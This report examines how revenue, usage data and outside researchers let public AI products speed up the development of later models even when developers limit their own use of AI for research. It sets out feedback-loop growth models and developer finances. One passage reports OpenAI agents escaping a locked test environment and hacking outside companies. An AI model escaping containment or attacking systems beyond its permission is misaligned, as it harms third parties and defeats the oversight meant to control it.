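# How public AI products speed up AI progress even when developers limit their own use of AI for research

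## Internal use, public release and the routes from one model to the next

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability available. They use their own models to help build the next ones. This is one form of recursive AI progress, which is any process in which today's models help produce better ones. In 2026 developers, their employees and policy researchers began to debate whether and how to slow it, and they have mostly discussed how staff use models inside the companies. But selling a model can also speed up the development of its successors. Revenue from customers pays for chips, customers' activity leaves records to train on, and some customers are AI researchers themselves.

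### From the end of training to public release

A finished model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", plus the software that runs it. Running the model to produce answers or actions is called inference, and each run uses chips and electricity. Whoever holds the weights decides who can run the model.

A developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new model. The internal use that matters here is AI research, meaning all the work that produces better models (ideas, code, experiments, data and training runs), rather than tasks such as drafting emails or checking contracts. The developer may then give the model only to selected organisations; GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists several of these trusted-access releases from the first five months of 2026. Public release follows, through an app such as ChatGPT or through a paid interface (an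 API) that lets other companies' software use the model. Some developers also publish the weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, went through most of these stages. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company first spent 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage its internal systems, then opened it to staff on 24 February. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that only a limited set of partners would get the model, for defensive cybersecurity work, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), fifteen weeks after staff got access to Mythos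 Preview. Export controls then forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026).

It is hard to know how typical this is, because US law requires little disclosure of how far internal models are ahead of public ones and outsiders mostly have to generalise from a handful of examples. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, put the usual head start at "weeks to months" in an essay for the newsletter Noahpinion. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* gives two longer cases from OpenAI, which finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before release and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. But the same essay says companies now tend to release models soon after training and testing because of competition. Mythos doesn't fit that pattern well, though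 its cyber capabilities made it unusual.

The gap also has causes other than delay. *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 essay on outside safety researchers, guesses at a future lag of three to six months and lists other causes: models that are never released, prices and rate limits, missing tools for fine-tuning, and safeguards that apply to customers but not staff. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, restrict its use for AI research. Anthropic designed it to pass requests on some topics, including the training of frontier models, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and expected this to happen in under 5% of sessions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic at first silently degraded Fable 5's answers to requests about training frontier models, then switched to openly moving those users to the weaker model.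 Customers can therefore pay for the newest model and still be unable to use it for the work that would speed up AI progress most directly.

### What goes into a better model

Four inputs do most of the work: researchers, compute, data and algorithms. A model can add to each, in rather different ways.

A model can add to a lab's research capacity by doing some of its researchers' work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which agents running on Claude worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The test measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000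 of compute. Humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The test is therefore good evidence that models can carry out experiments, but weaker evidence that they can choose which experiments are worth doing.

Compute means chips and time on them, used for training, experiments and serving users. A model can earn money to pay for chips, and it can make existing chips do more work. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against treating the speed-up as a gain in real training runs, because it depends heavily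 on how inefficient the starting code is.

Data is the text, worked problems and judgements of quality that a model learns from. Older models already supply some of it. According to Anthropic's system card, the training mix for Mythos Preview included synthetic data from other models. Paid workers supplied judgements about which answers they preferred. Customers produce usage data, which is the record of what they ask, accept, reject, correct and rate, including step-by-step logs of AI agents at work.

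Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into capability. Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, which means a developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. A model contributes when people use it to search for such improvements, and those people need not work for the company that made it.

The inputs also limit one another. Anthropic writes that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a team can run and how fast. Its staff hit a different limit when Claude began producing code faster than humans could review it. A developer with enormous amounts of AI labour but a fixed number of chips would probably still speed up, but by less than one would expect from the labour alone.

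### Why the argument is about internal use

Another reason, besides the head start, is that gains from internal use return to the same company almost at once. If a model helps an engineer find a faster training method on Monday, the team can try it on Tuesday, with no sale, data-centre contract or published paper in between. Staff also work with the company's training code and unpublished results, which customers don't see. These advantages could grow over time because companies have an incentive to keep their most capable models internal. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that once a model can do the work of software engineers and researchers, selling access to it gives competitors the same tool.

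The risks that people fear most come from companies' internal use of AI. The Institute for Progress lists reduced human oversight and a widening gap between a company's private models and everyone else's, which would concentrate power in that company. A slow, public feedback process would give governments and rivals more time to notice what was happening.

In November 2026, after an investigation inside Anthropic, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models. From public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and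 that the trend was otherwise unchanged.

The cause of the speed-up is more disputed than its existence. METR attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty", but Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence and was about to list its shares. Dean Ball of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity in *Iron Makes Iron*, relays another objection, that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing even faster than its capabilities. If that spending is the main cause, some of the apparent effect of internal use is really due to money, part of which came from customers.

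### The calls for pacing

Anthropic's June essay was partly a warning about recursive self-improvement, its term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company said this had not happened yet. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and expected to slow or pause its own if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It saw much less point in one company stopping alone, since that would mainly change who was in the lead.

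On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later employees of several frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and later passed 1,300. The signers say that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

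The letter doesn't define "pace", but in August the Institute for Progress proposed a definition. Governments and companies would first identify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, incentives would push it to move compute and talent from that research to safety work, societal resilience, or wider use of existing AI, including inference for customers and new applications. The institute accepts that AI might still improve much faster under this approach than it does today.

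That last use of the compute opens the public routes, because chips that serve customers earn revenue, generate usage data and put a capable model in the hands of people who may be doing AI research themselves. The institute treats one such route as a problem. It wants US agencies to help companies fight adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model without permission. It presents wider use of AI in general as a benefit, which it may well be, but its proposal would shift compute towards serving customers, which pays for the next model.

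An internal-use limit is a rule or pledge that restricts which models a developer may use for its own AI research, or how much it may use them. At the end of November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one (Parekh, 2026). Ball supports laws that keep humans in practical control of AI development, but he thinks the wider fear of recursion could lead people to treat every use of AI to improve AI as pathological, though the field has long worked that way.

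### What stays open when staff stop

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out that halting the development of more powerful models would not mean switching off ChatGPT; people could go on using the products they have. A limit on internal use is milder than a halt, because staff keep training new models, only without the newest one's help, and the product stays on sale. At least three routes from that product to its successor would remain: money, usage data, and outsiders, meaning independent researchers and rival developers.

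Suppose a developer finishes Model A in January and forbids its staff to use it for any AI research. The model goes on sale in March, and the company starts work on Model B.

A public release brings in money first. Banks and software firms pay for Model A, investors see the sales and put in more, and the developer rents more chips. Its researchers can then run more experiments and a larger training run for Model B, even if Model A wrote none of their code. This route is slower than internal use, especially where someone has to build the data centre first, but developers depend on it. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recoup their costs in the few months when a new model is broadly available and competitors have not caught up, and that investors in $100 billion data centres are counting on a worldwide market.

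Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests that a developer might keep its best model to itself and sell only products built with it, though it says this would probably destroy API revenue. *Model access for third-parties* puts the chance that Mythos-level models are the last to be widely available at perhaps 10%. If that happened, the products would still bring in money and usage data, and outside researchers would be the main ones to lose out.

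Usage data builds up as people work. A programmer asks Model A to repair a failing program, rejects the first attempt, corrects the second, and accepts the third once the tests pass. The log contains a real problem, two failures and a working solution. If its terms with the customer allow it, the developer can train Model B on thousands of such logs, or use them to find the kinds of task Model A fails at. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) also describes a small group of customers who test a model days before release, and whose assessments shape the version that ships.

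People outside the company also use Model A for AI research. A doctoral student uses it to run a few hundred small experiments and publishes a cheaper way to train models. The developer's staff read the paper and apply the method to Model B. The rule permits this because it restricts their own use of Model A, not their use of what others discovered with it. Meanwhile, engineers at a rival company use Model A to write training code, as far as its safeguards allow, and release a better model, which gives the first developer a reason to hurry.

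If the developer had published Model A's weights, it could not enforce any safeguards on this work. Keeping the weights private may delay unrestricted use for only a limited time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If that lag holds, by around July anyone could download a model roughly as capable as Model A and use it for any AI research they liked.

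## A model of the feedback loops, with and without internal use

When the developer in the last example barred its staff from using Model A, Model A could still speed up the development of Model B by three routes. Those routes might only help somewhat, or they might be strong enough to make each generation arrive faster than the one before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that helps to tell these cases apart. The model starts with a single feedback loop and adds others step by step, ending with revenue and data.

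They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people define it so differently, as two of the nine explain in a July 2026 note for METR. Instead, they test for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even though no input from outside the loops is growing.

### From ideas to AI researchers

The model starts from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, Jones's model describes how researchers raise algorithmic efficiency, written $A$. If $A$ doubles, a developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, $A$ rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

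The rate at which researchers improve algorithms, $\dot{A}$, depends on the number of researchers, $L$, and on $A$ itself. Past progress can make the next improvement easier, for instance by making experiments cheaper, or harder, because people tend to find the easy ideas first. Economists measure such effects with an elasticity, here $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$, which is the percentage change in $\dot{A}$ when $A$ rises by one percent and $L$ stays fixed.

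If that elasticity is exactly 1, algorithms improve by the same percentage every year. If it is below 1, growth slows, and if it is above 1, growth accelerates. This is because each doubling is twice as big as the last, so researchers have to work twice as fast just to keep the doubling time constant. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give human population as an example of accelerating growth. It took about 1,100 years to go from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to go from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion, because more people meant more farmers and more people inventing better ways to farm.

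Research alone rarely works like this. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more researchers. Estimates for AI algorithms are also below 1 unless another feedback loop contributes.

The next step supplies that other loop. AI capabilities, $C$, depend on algorithmic efficiency and on training compute, $T$, and capable models now do some of the research. Better algorithms therefore yield better models, which find better algorithms. This is the core feedback loop, and its strength is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose one percent more algorithmic efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5%, and one percent more capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.6%. The loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. Because the elasticities multiply, one weak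 link weakens the whole loop and one broken link stops it. Separate loops add up, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The core loop only has to make up the shortfall from ordinary research. If the first term is 0.5, a core loop of 0.6 is enough.

The two METR authors consider the link from capabilities to research the most uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits this link into the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Improving the second factor is like hiring more researchers of the same quality. A model with only the second factor would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first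 GPT models, and that seems implausible.

### Where the core loop can stall

Elasticities change as inputs become scarce. To show how, Cunningham and colleagues add experimental compute ($E$), the inference compute that runs AI researchers ($K$), and data ($D$) as inputs. AI agents add less to research once there are too few people to choose experiments or too few chips to run them.

A core loop can therefore pass the threshold for a while and then drop back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes whose costs add up, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Once that process is cheap, almost all the remaining cost comes from the other, and improving the first one further hardly reduces the total. Some gains also have a limit. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient.

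Revenue can relieve some of these shortages, because a developer can buy chips and data with it. The two kinds of loop may even depend on each other. The authors give an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to exploit them:

$$C = \min(A,T)\times T$$

Once $A$ is larger than $T$, more algorithmic progress does not raise capabilities, while each extra one percent of training compute raises them by about two percent. A company in that position would lose no capability by banning AI from its research until it had bought more chips. The paper uses this case because there is evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large training scales than at small ones. It also offers a less restrictive explanation: researchers looked for algorithms suited to huge training runs because compute kept growing, and they might look for different ones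 if it stopped.

### Revenue and data

The last version of the model adds economic output, $Y$. More capable AI raises output, which pays for more compute for training, experiments and AI researchers, and growth also generates data. There are now five quantities that build up over time, and each can affect the others. The authors put the elasticities between them into a matrix and check whether its dominant eigenvalue, a single number for how strongly the five reinforce one another, is above 1. For this model the check reduces to a sum of three terms:

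$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} \;+\; \varepsilon_{Y,C}\left(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D}\right) \;+\; \varepsilon_{Y,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},E}+\varepsilon_{\dot{A},K}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} \;>\; 1$$

The first term is the core loop again, divided by the shortfall that ordinary research leaves, $1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$. If the core loop is 0.3 and the shortfall is 0.5, the term is 0.6.

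The second term is the loop through training compute and data, in which revenue pays for a larger training run and more data for the next model, with no new inventions required. The product $\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,T}$ is the percentage by which output rises when training compute rises by one percent. If it were above 1, this loop could sustain acceleration without any improvement in algorithms. The three-term formula assumes that the second term is below 1, since otherwise this loop alone would be enough and there would be nothing left to test.

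The third term is the loop through research compute. Revenue pays for experiments and for running AI researchers, who improve the algorithms behind the next model. Like the second term, this loop starts with revenue, but it works only if the research succeeds.

### Removing internal use

Cunningham and colleagues do not discuss restrictions on internal use, but their condition can be adapted to them. Take a complete internal-use limit, under which a developer's staff run none of its models for AI research, and assume for now that they do not turn to anyone else's. Capabilities then no longer affect the rate of algorithmic improvement directly, so $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}$ is zero and the core term disappears. Compute for AI researchers has no use either, so $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},K}$ is also zero. What remains is:

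$$\varepsilon_{Y,C}\left(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D}+\frac{\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{\dot{A},E}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}}\right) > 1$$

The feedback loops through training compute, data and experimental compute remain when a developer limits internal use, and each is multiplied by $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$, which measures how strongly revenue responds to model capability. A complete limit on internal use would therefore end the feedback if better models brought in no more money than worse ones. If they bring in much more, progress could keep accelerating even with humans doing all the research.

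The table below shows an invented case. Ordinary research has an elasticity of 0.5, and the core loop has a strength of 0.3 before the division. A 1% increase in either training compute or algorithmic efficiency raises revenue by 0.3%, and a 1% increase in data raises it by 0.1%. Algorithmic improvement has an elasticity of 0.2 with respect to each of experimental compute and AI labour. In the last column, revenue responds twice as strongly to capabilities.

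| Route | No limit | Complete limit | Complete limit, revenue twice as responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core loop | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Training compute | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Data | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Experimental compute | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| AI labour bought with revenue | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum (acceleration if above 1) | 1.24 | 0.52 | 1.04 |

With these numbers, the limit removes more than half of the feedback and ends self-sustaining acceleration, unless revenue is very responsive. Nobody has good estimates for most of the real values. The paper's own rough calibration covers only the core loop and puts it below the threshold for now.

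Even when the sum $S$ is below 1, the loops can speed up progress substantially. If the number of human researchers grows at a constant rate, the steady-growth solution to the same equations has capabilities growing $1/(1-S)$ times as fast as they would without any of the loops in the table. At $S = 0.52$, that is about twice as fast. A limit on developers' own use of AI could therefore stop self-sustaining acceleration while leaving this speedup from the public routes in place.

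The value in the experimental compute row might also grow under a limit, because a developer that couldn't spend money on AI researchers would probably spend some of it on more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling all of a company's research inputs would double its research effort. The inputs' weights then add up to one, so removing AI labour shifts its weight onto human researchers, experiments or both.

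The limit's effect on the AI labour row is uncertain, but one METR experiment suggests it could be small. Researchers had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, whereas returns to human work levelled off at much higher spending. The agents' results come from a single run on a single task, so they are weak evidence about what a frontier developer could get from millions of dollars of AI labour.

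Actual rules are milder than a complete ban. Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may help with research adds a two-week delay to the link from capabilities to research but doesn't remove it. The condition contains no delays, so the sum doesn't change. A rule that barred only the newest model would also keep the core loop running, with staff always one generation behind.

### What the condition takes for granted

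The surviving terms depend on Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that one percent more output brings one percent more new training compute, research compute and data. That makes sense for a company that always spends the same share of its revenue on these inputs at unchanged prices. But the assumption could be wrong in either direction. Investors may give a company with a better model much more than it has earned so far, while a developer that earns more by charging the same customers higher prices gets no extra usage data from them.

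In the paper, output can mean either the whole economy's GDP or one firm's revenue. If it means GDP, AI has to make the economy noticeably larger before the loop has much effect. The paper describes effects at the level of a single firm as "self-evidently already occurring". Revenue is more relevant to a discussion of limits on developers, but using it assumes that a firm can buy more chips without pushing up their price, which is less plausible if every frontier developer expands at once.

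The condition also holds the number of human researchers fixed. In practice, a developer can use its revenue to hire more of them, and the paper lists researchers among the things an AI firm's budget pays for. Leaving out this hiring makes the public routes look somewhat weaker than they are.

A larger simplification is that one number, $C$, stands for both the ability to do AI research and the ability to earn money. A separate version of the model splits $C$ into narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, and broad ones, which raise economic output. Models could then become much better at optimising training code without becoming much more useful to a hospital or a law firm, which would accelerate the core loop but not the economic loops. An internal-use limit would do more to stop this narrow kind of acceleration, because the routes it leaves open depend on broad capabilities, which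 would improve more slowly. The two kinds of capability overlap, though, since many customers pay for the same coding skills that AI researchers use.

### Several developers, and the time a loop takes

When applied to a single firm, the condition omits outsiders who do AI research with a public model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, considers several developers whose improvements spread through published research, shared software, staff who change jobs and access to the same models. For each developer, he takes the ratio of the boost that better AI gives to the productivity of later research to the rate at which research gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, gains grow from one generation of models to the next. He shows that a group of developers can be above 1 together even when each is below 1 alone.

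For example, two identical developers might each get 0.6 from their own models and 0.5 from the other's improvements, for a total of 1.1 each. A rule that barred both from using their own models would cut this to 0.5. But with four developers that each got 0.4 from each of the other three, the same rule would leave 1.2. These numbers are again invented, and they apply only if staff may still use what rivals publish and sell. A rule that also covered rivals' models would stop much of that exchange.

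In Burtsev's basic model, more compute or spending speeds up research without moving the threshold, because the spending comes from outside the loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, spending is part of the loop, because revenue from capable AI models funds it. Someone who thinks internal use is what matters could reasonably prefer Burtsev's version. Which one fits better depends on how much developers' budgets respond to the capability of their AI models, an empirical question about $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$.

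Burtsev also includes the time an improvement takes to lead to better research, which the three-term condition leaves out. This delay limits how quickly gains can compound, however fast the research goes. With a ratio of 2, gains can at most double once per cycle. A loop with a three-month cycle could therefore multiply an initial gain by 16 within a year. If the loop had to wait two years for a new data centre, the same ratio would multiply the gain by about 1.4 over a year. Two loops can therefore contribute equally to the sum but give a government very different amounts of time to respond. Cunningham and colleagues leave the larger economic loops out of their calibration partly because they expect those loops to be slower than the core loop.

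### The loops across the whole economy

The eigenvalue test comes from an earlier paper with a wider scope, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). It models an economy with two feedback loops and several research sectors, including AI software and computer hardware. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if the two loops together overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

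In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks in every other sector makes output go to infinity within six years. Infinite output is impossible in a real economy, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would become extremely fast until something outside the model stopped it.

Their plain-language summary, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, adds that if AI took over an equal share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for explosive growth. If a ban kept AI out of software research and AI took over 5% of tasks in every other sector, the economy would be well below that threshold. In this simulation, growth becomes explosive only because AI also works on AI software, which supports those who worry most about internal use. But the software sector in the model includes everyone who does AI research.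 A limit on a few frontier developers would leave rivals and universities free to automate their research, and the other sectors could reach the threshold without software research if AI took over enough of their work.

The 13% figure depends on the generous assumption that tasks only humans can do never hold back the rest. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that these tasks would create bottlenecks, so adding more AI workers would achieve less and less. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, but find that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They also warn that an economy only just above the threshold might take many decades to reach dramatic growth.

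In their model, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. The engineers who do this research mostly work at chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and they can use publicly released models. If those models help them design better chips, AI developers get more computing power for their money, even if those developers bar their own staff from using AI for research.

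## Revenue from customers as funding for research compute

Under a complete internal-use limit, every feedback loop left in Cunningham and colleagues' formula passes through revenue. How much those loops matter depends on how much of each customer's payment goes to chips for research. Part of the payment covers the cost of serving that customer. The developer can spend the rest on research, and can also cite its sales when asking investors and lenders for more money. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

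### Anthropic's budget in 2025

Epoch AI reconstructed Anthropic's 2025 budget from press reports. The company had $4.5 billion of revenue and spent $2.7 billion on compute to serve its customers, which left $1.8 billion, a gross margin of 40%. That could have paid for about 44% of the $4.1 billion it spent on research compute, and investors covered the rest.

However, the $1.8 billion also had to help cover another $2.9 billion in salaries and other costs. Money from customers and investors is interchangeable, so it is more useful to ask what Anthropic could have afforded with no customers at all. Suppose investors had still put in $5.2 billion, the amount by which costs exceeded revenue, and salaries and other costs had stayed the same. Anthropic would then have had $2.3 billion for research compute, again 44% less than it actually spent. Needing fewer sales staff would have made this reduction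 a little smaller. But investors would probably have put in less money if Anthropic had nothing to sell, which could make the reduction much larger.

Anthropic's prospectus lists 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion, close to Epoch's figure, and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Epoch used a smaller projected loss that excluded depreciation and probably some other costs. Based on the prospectus, revenue covered about 36% of Anthropic's operating costs in 2025, up from 11% in 2024.

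OpenAI was in much the same position. According to leaked accounts reported in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, so customers covered about 38% of its costs. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

### From a sale to a training run

A new Anthropic model starts to bring in money almost as soon as it goes on sale, because most of the company's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each use. Turning that money into research takes much longer. Anthropic usually books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Part of that time is spent delivering and installing chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that a chip is first used between six weeks and six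 months after it is sold.

Researchers then need time to turn the compute into a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) matches each company's research spending with the models it released about three months later. Based on these figures, if a developer orders more capacity after a successful launch, the first models to benefit will probably come out 15 to 21 months after the order.

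Most spending on research compute pays for work other than the final training runs of released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, by Denain and Wu's estimate, and less than 10% of that went on those final runs. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took about 12% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. If developers spend extra revenue in the same proportions, most of it will pay for experimental compute and much less will go to the final run. The effect of extra revenue on the next model therefore depends heavily on how much researchers learn from additional experiments.

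Borrowing can help a developer get chips sooner, because lenders pay for them before the sales have happened. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one case. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion expansion of its computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. A company created solely for this deal arranged to borrow $34.5 billion, buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Other companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres for the expansion. The first racks of chips were going into service by August 2026, and lenders expected to have paid out around $24 billion for chips by summer 2027.

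The lenders were relying on sales that Anthropic had not yet made, and most wanted protection. Broadcom, which benefits when more of these chips go into use, agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the bulk of this protected debt. They charged 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion of debt, which has no such protection and is repaid last from Anthropic's lease payments. Epoch concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit frontier developers' compute in the near term.

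Much of the money for Anthropic's new chips arrived before the sales meant to pay for them, so the economic feedback loop can run faster than the 12-to-18-month delay suggests. If those sales never come, the loop can also reduce funding for research, because the lease payments will still be due.

### Sales overtake the compute bill

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* also puts the figure at nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It finds that compute spending is growing fourfold each year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

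The $9.86 billion covers both research and serving customers, but the split doesn't matter for the comparison with 2025 because revenue exceeded the total. Anthropic could have paid for all of its serving and research compute from sales and had about $7.1 billion left for salaries, fees to cloud companies and other costs. A year earlier it could not have done this, since it earned $2.5 billion and spent $4.38 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2025.

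Anthropic still made a small operating loss over the first nine months of 2026, when revenue from customers covered about 96% of its operating costs. Some of those costs, such as $2 billion of charges for matching donations, involved no cash, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September, before the prospectus came out, that developers' budgets depend mostly on investors' expectations and much less on current revenue. That was true of both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. It is still true of the compute Anthropic has ordered, but no longer of what the company pays for the compute it is using now. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that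 about half of this falls due before December 2030. Paying the full amount would take 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, so whoever signed these contracts must have expected far larger sales.

Investors appear to expect them too. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November and received about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that buyers ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available. Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic rents through cloud companies, agreed to buy $10 billion of the shares.

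### How developers divide their compute

Customers help pay for chips, but serving them also uses chips. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025, after giving research a larger share the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The table compares this split with Epoch's figures for three other developers. The last column repeats the calculation that gave 44% for Anthropic. The OpenAI row is rougher than the others because it applies the even split to a reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending and takes revenue from the leaked accounts.

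| Developer and period | Research compute | Serving compute | Research share | Research compute that sales could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8.2 billion | about $8.2 billion | 50% | 60% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | 44% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 11% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 10% |

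The companies with the most sales used the smallest share of their compute for research, but could pay for the most research from sales. OpenAI followed the same pattern over time. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024, so the $5 billion that Denain and Wu attribute to research was about three quarters of the total. In 2025, research fell to half of compute spending but rose to about $8 billion, because total compute spending had more than doubled.

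We would expect this if financing outweighs displacement, but it doesn't prove that it does. Investors paid for much of OpenAI's growth in 2025, and they might have paid for more research if the company had not been serving around a billion users, many of them on free accounts.

### When customers slow research down

A developer has a fixed number of chips on any given day, and chips that are serving customers cannot run experiments. Anthropic says in its filing that customers have consistently wanted more compute than the company had. One reason is that it underestimated its growth. Epoch AI noted reports from early 2026 that Anthropic expected revenue to grow fourfold or less that year. Over the first nine months, revenue was 13 times higher than a year before.

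Underestimating growth was probably safer than overestimating it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company that buys compute for tenfold growth and gets fivefold growth goes bankrupt, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). A company that buys too little can at least try to rent more. In the third quarter, Anthropic obtained $5 billion of compute through short-term deals, equal to about half of its compute bill for the quarter. These deals were much more expensive than its long-term contracts and were the main reason it slipped back into an operating loss. The accounts don't show how many experiments its researchers had to postpone.

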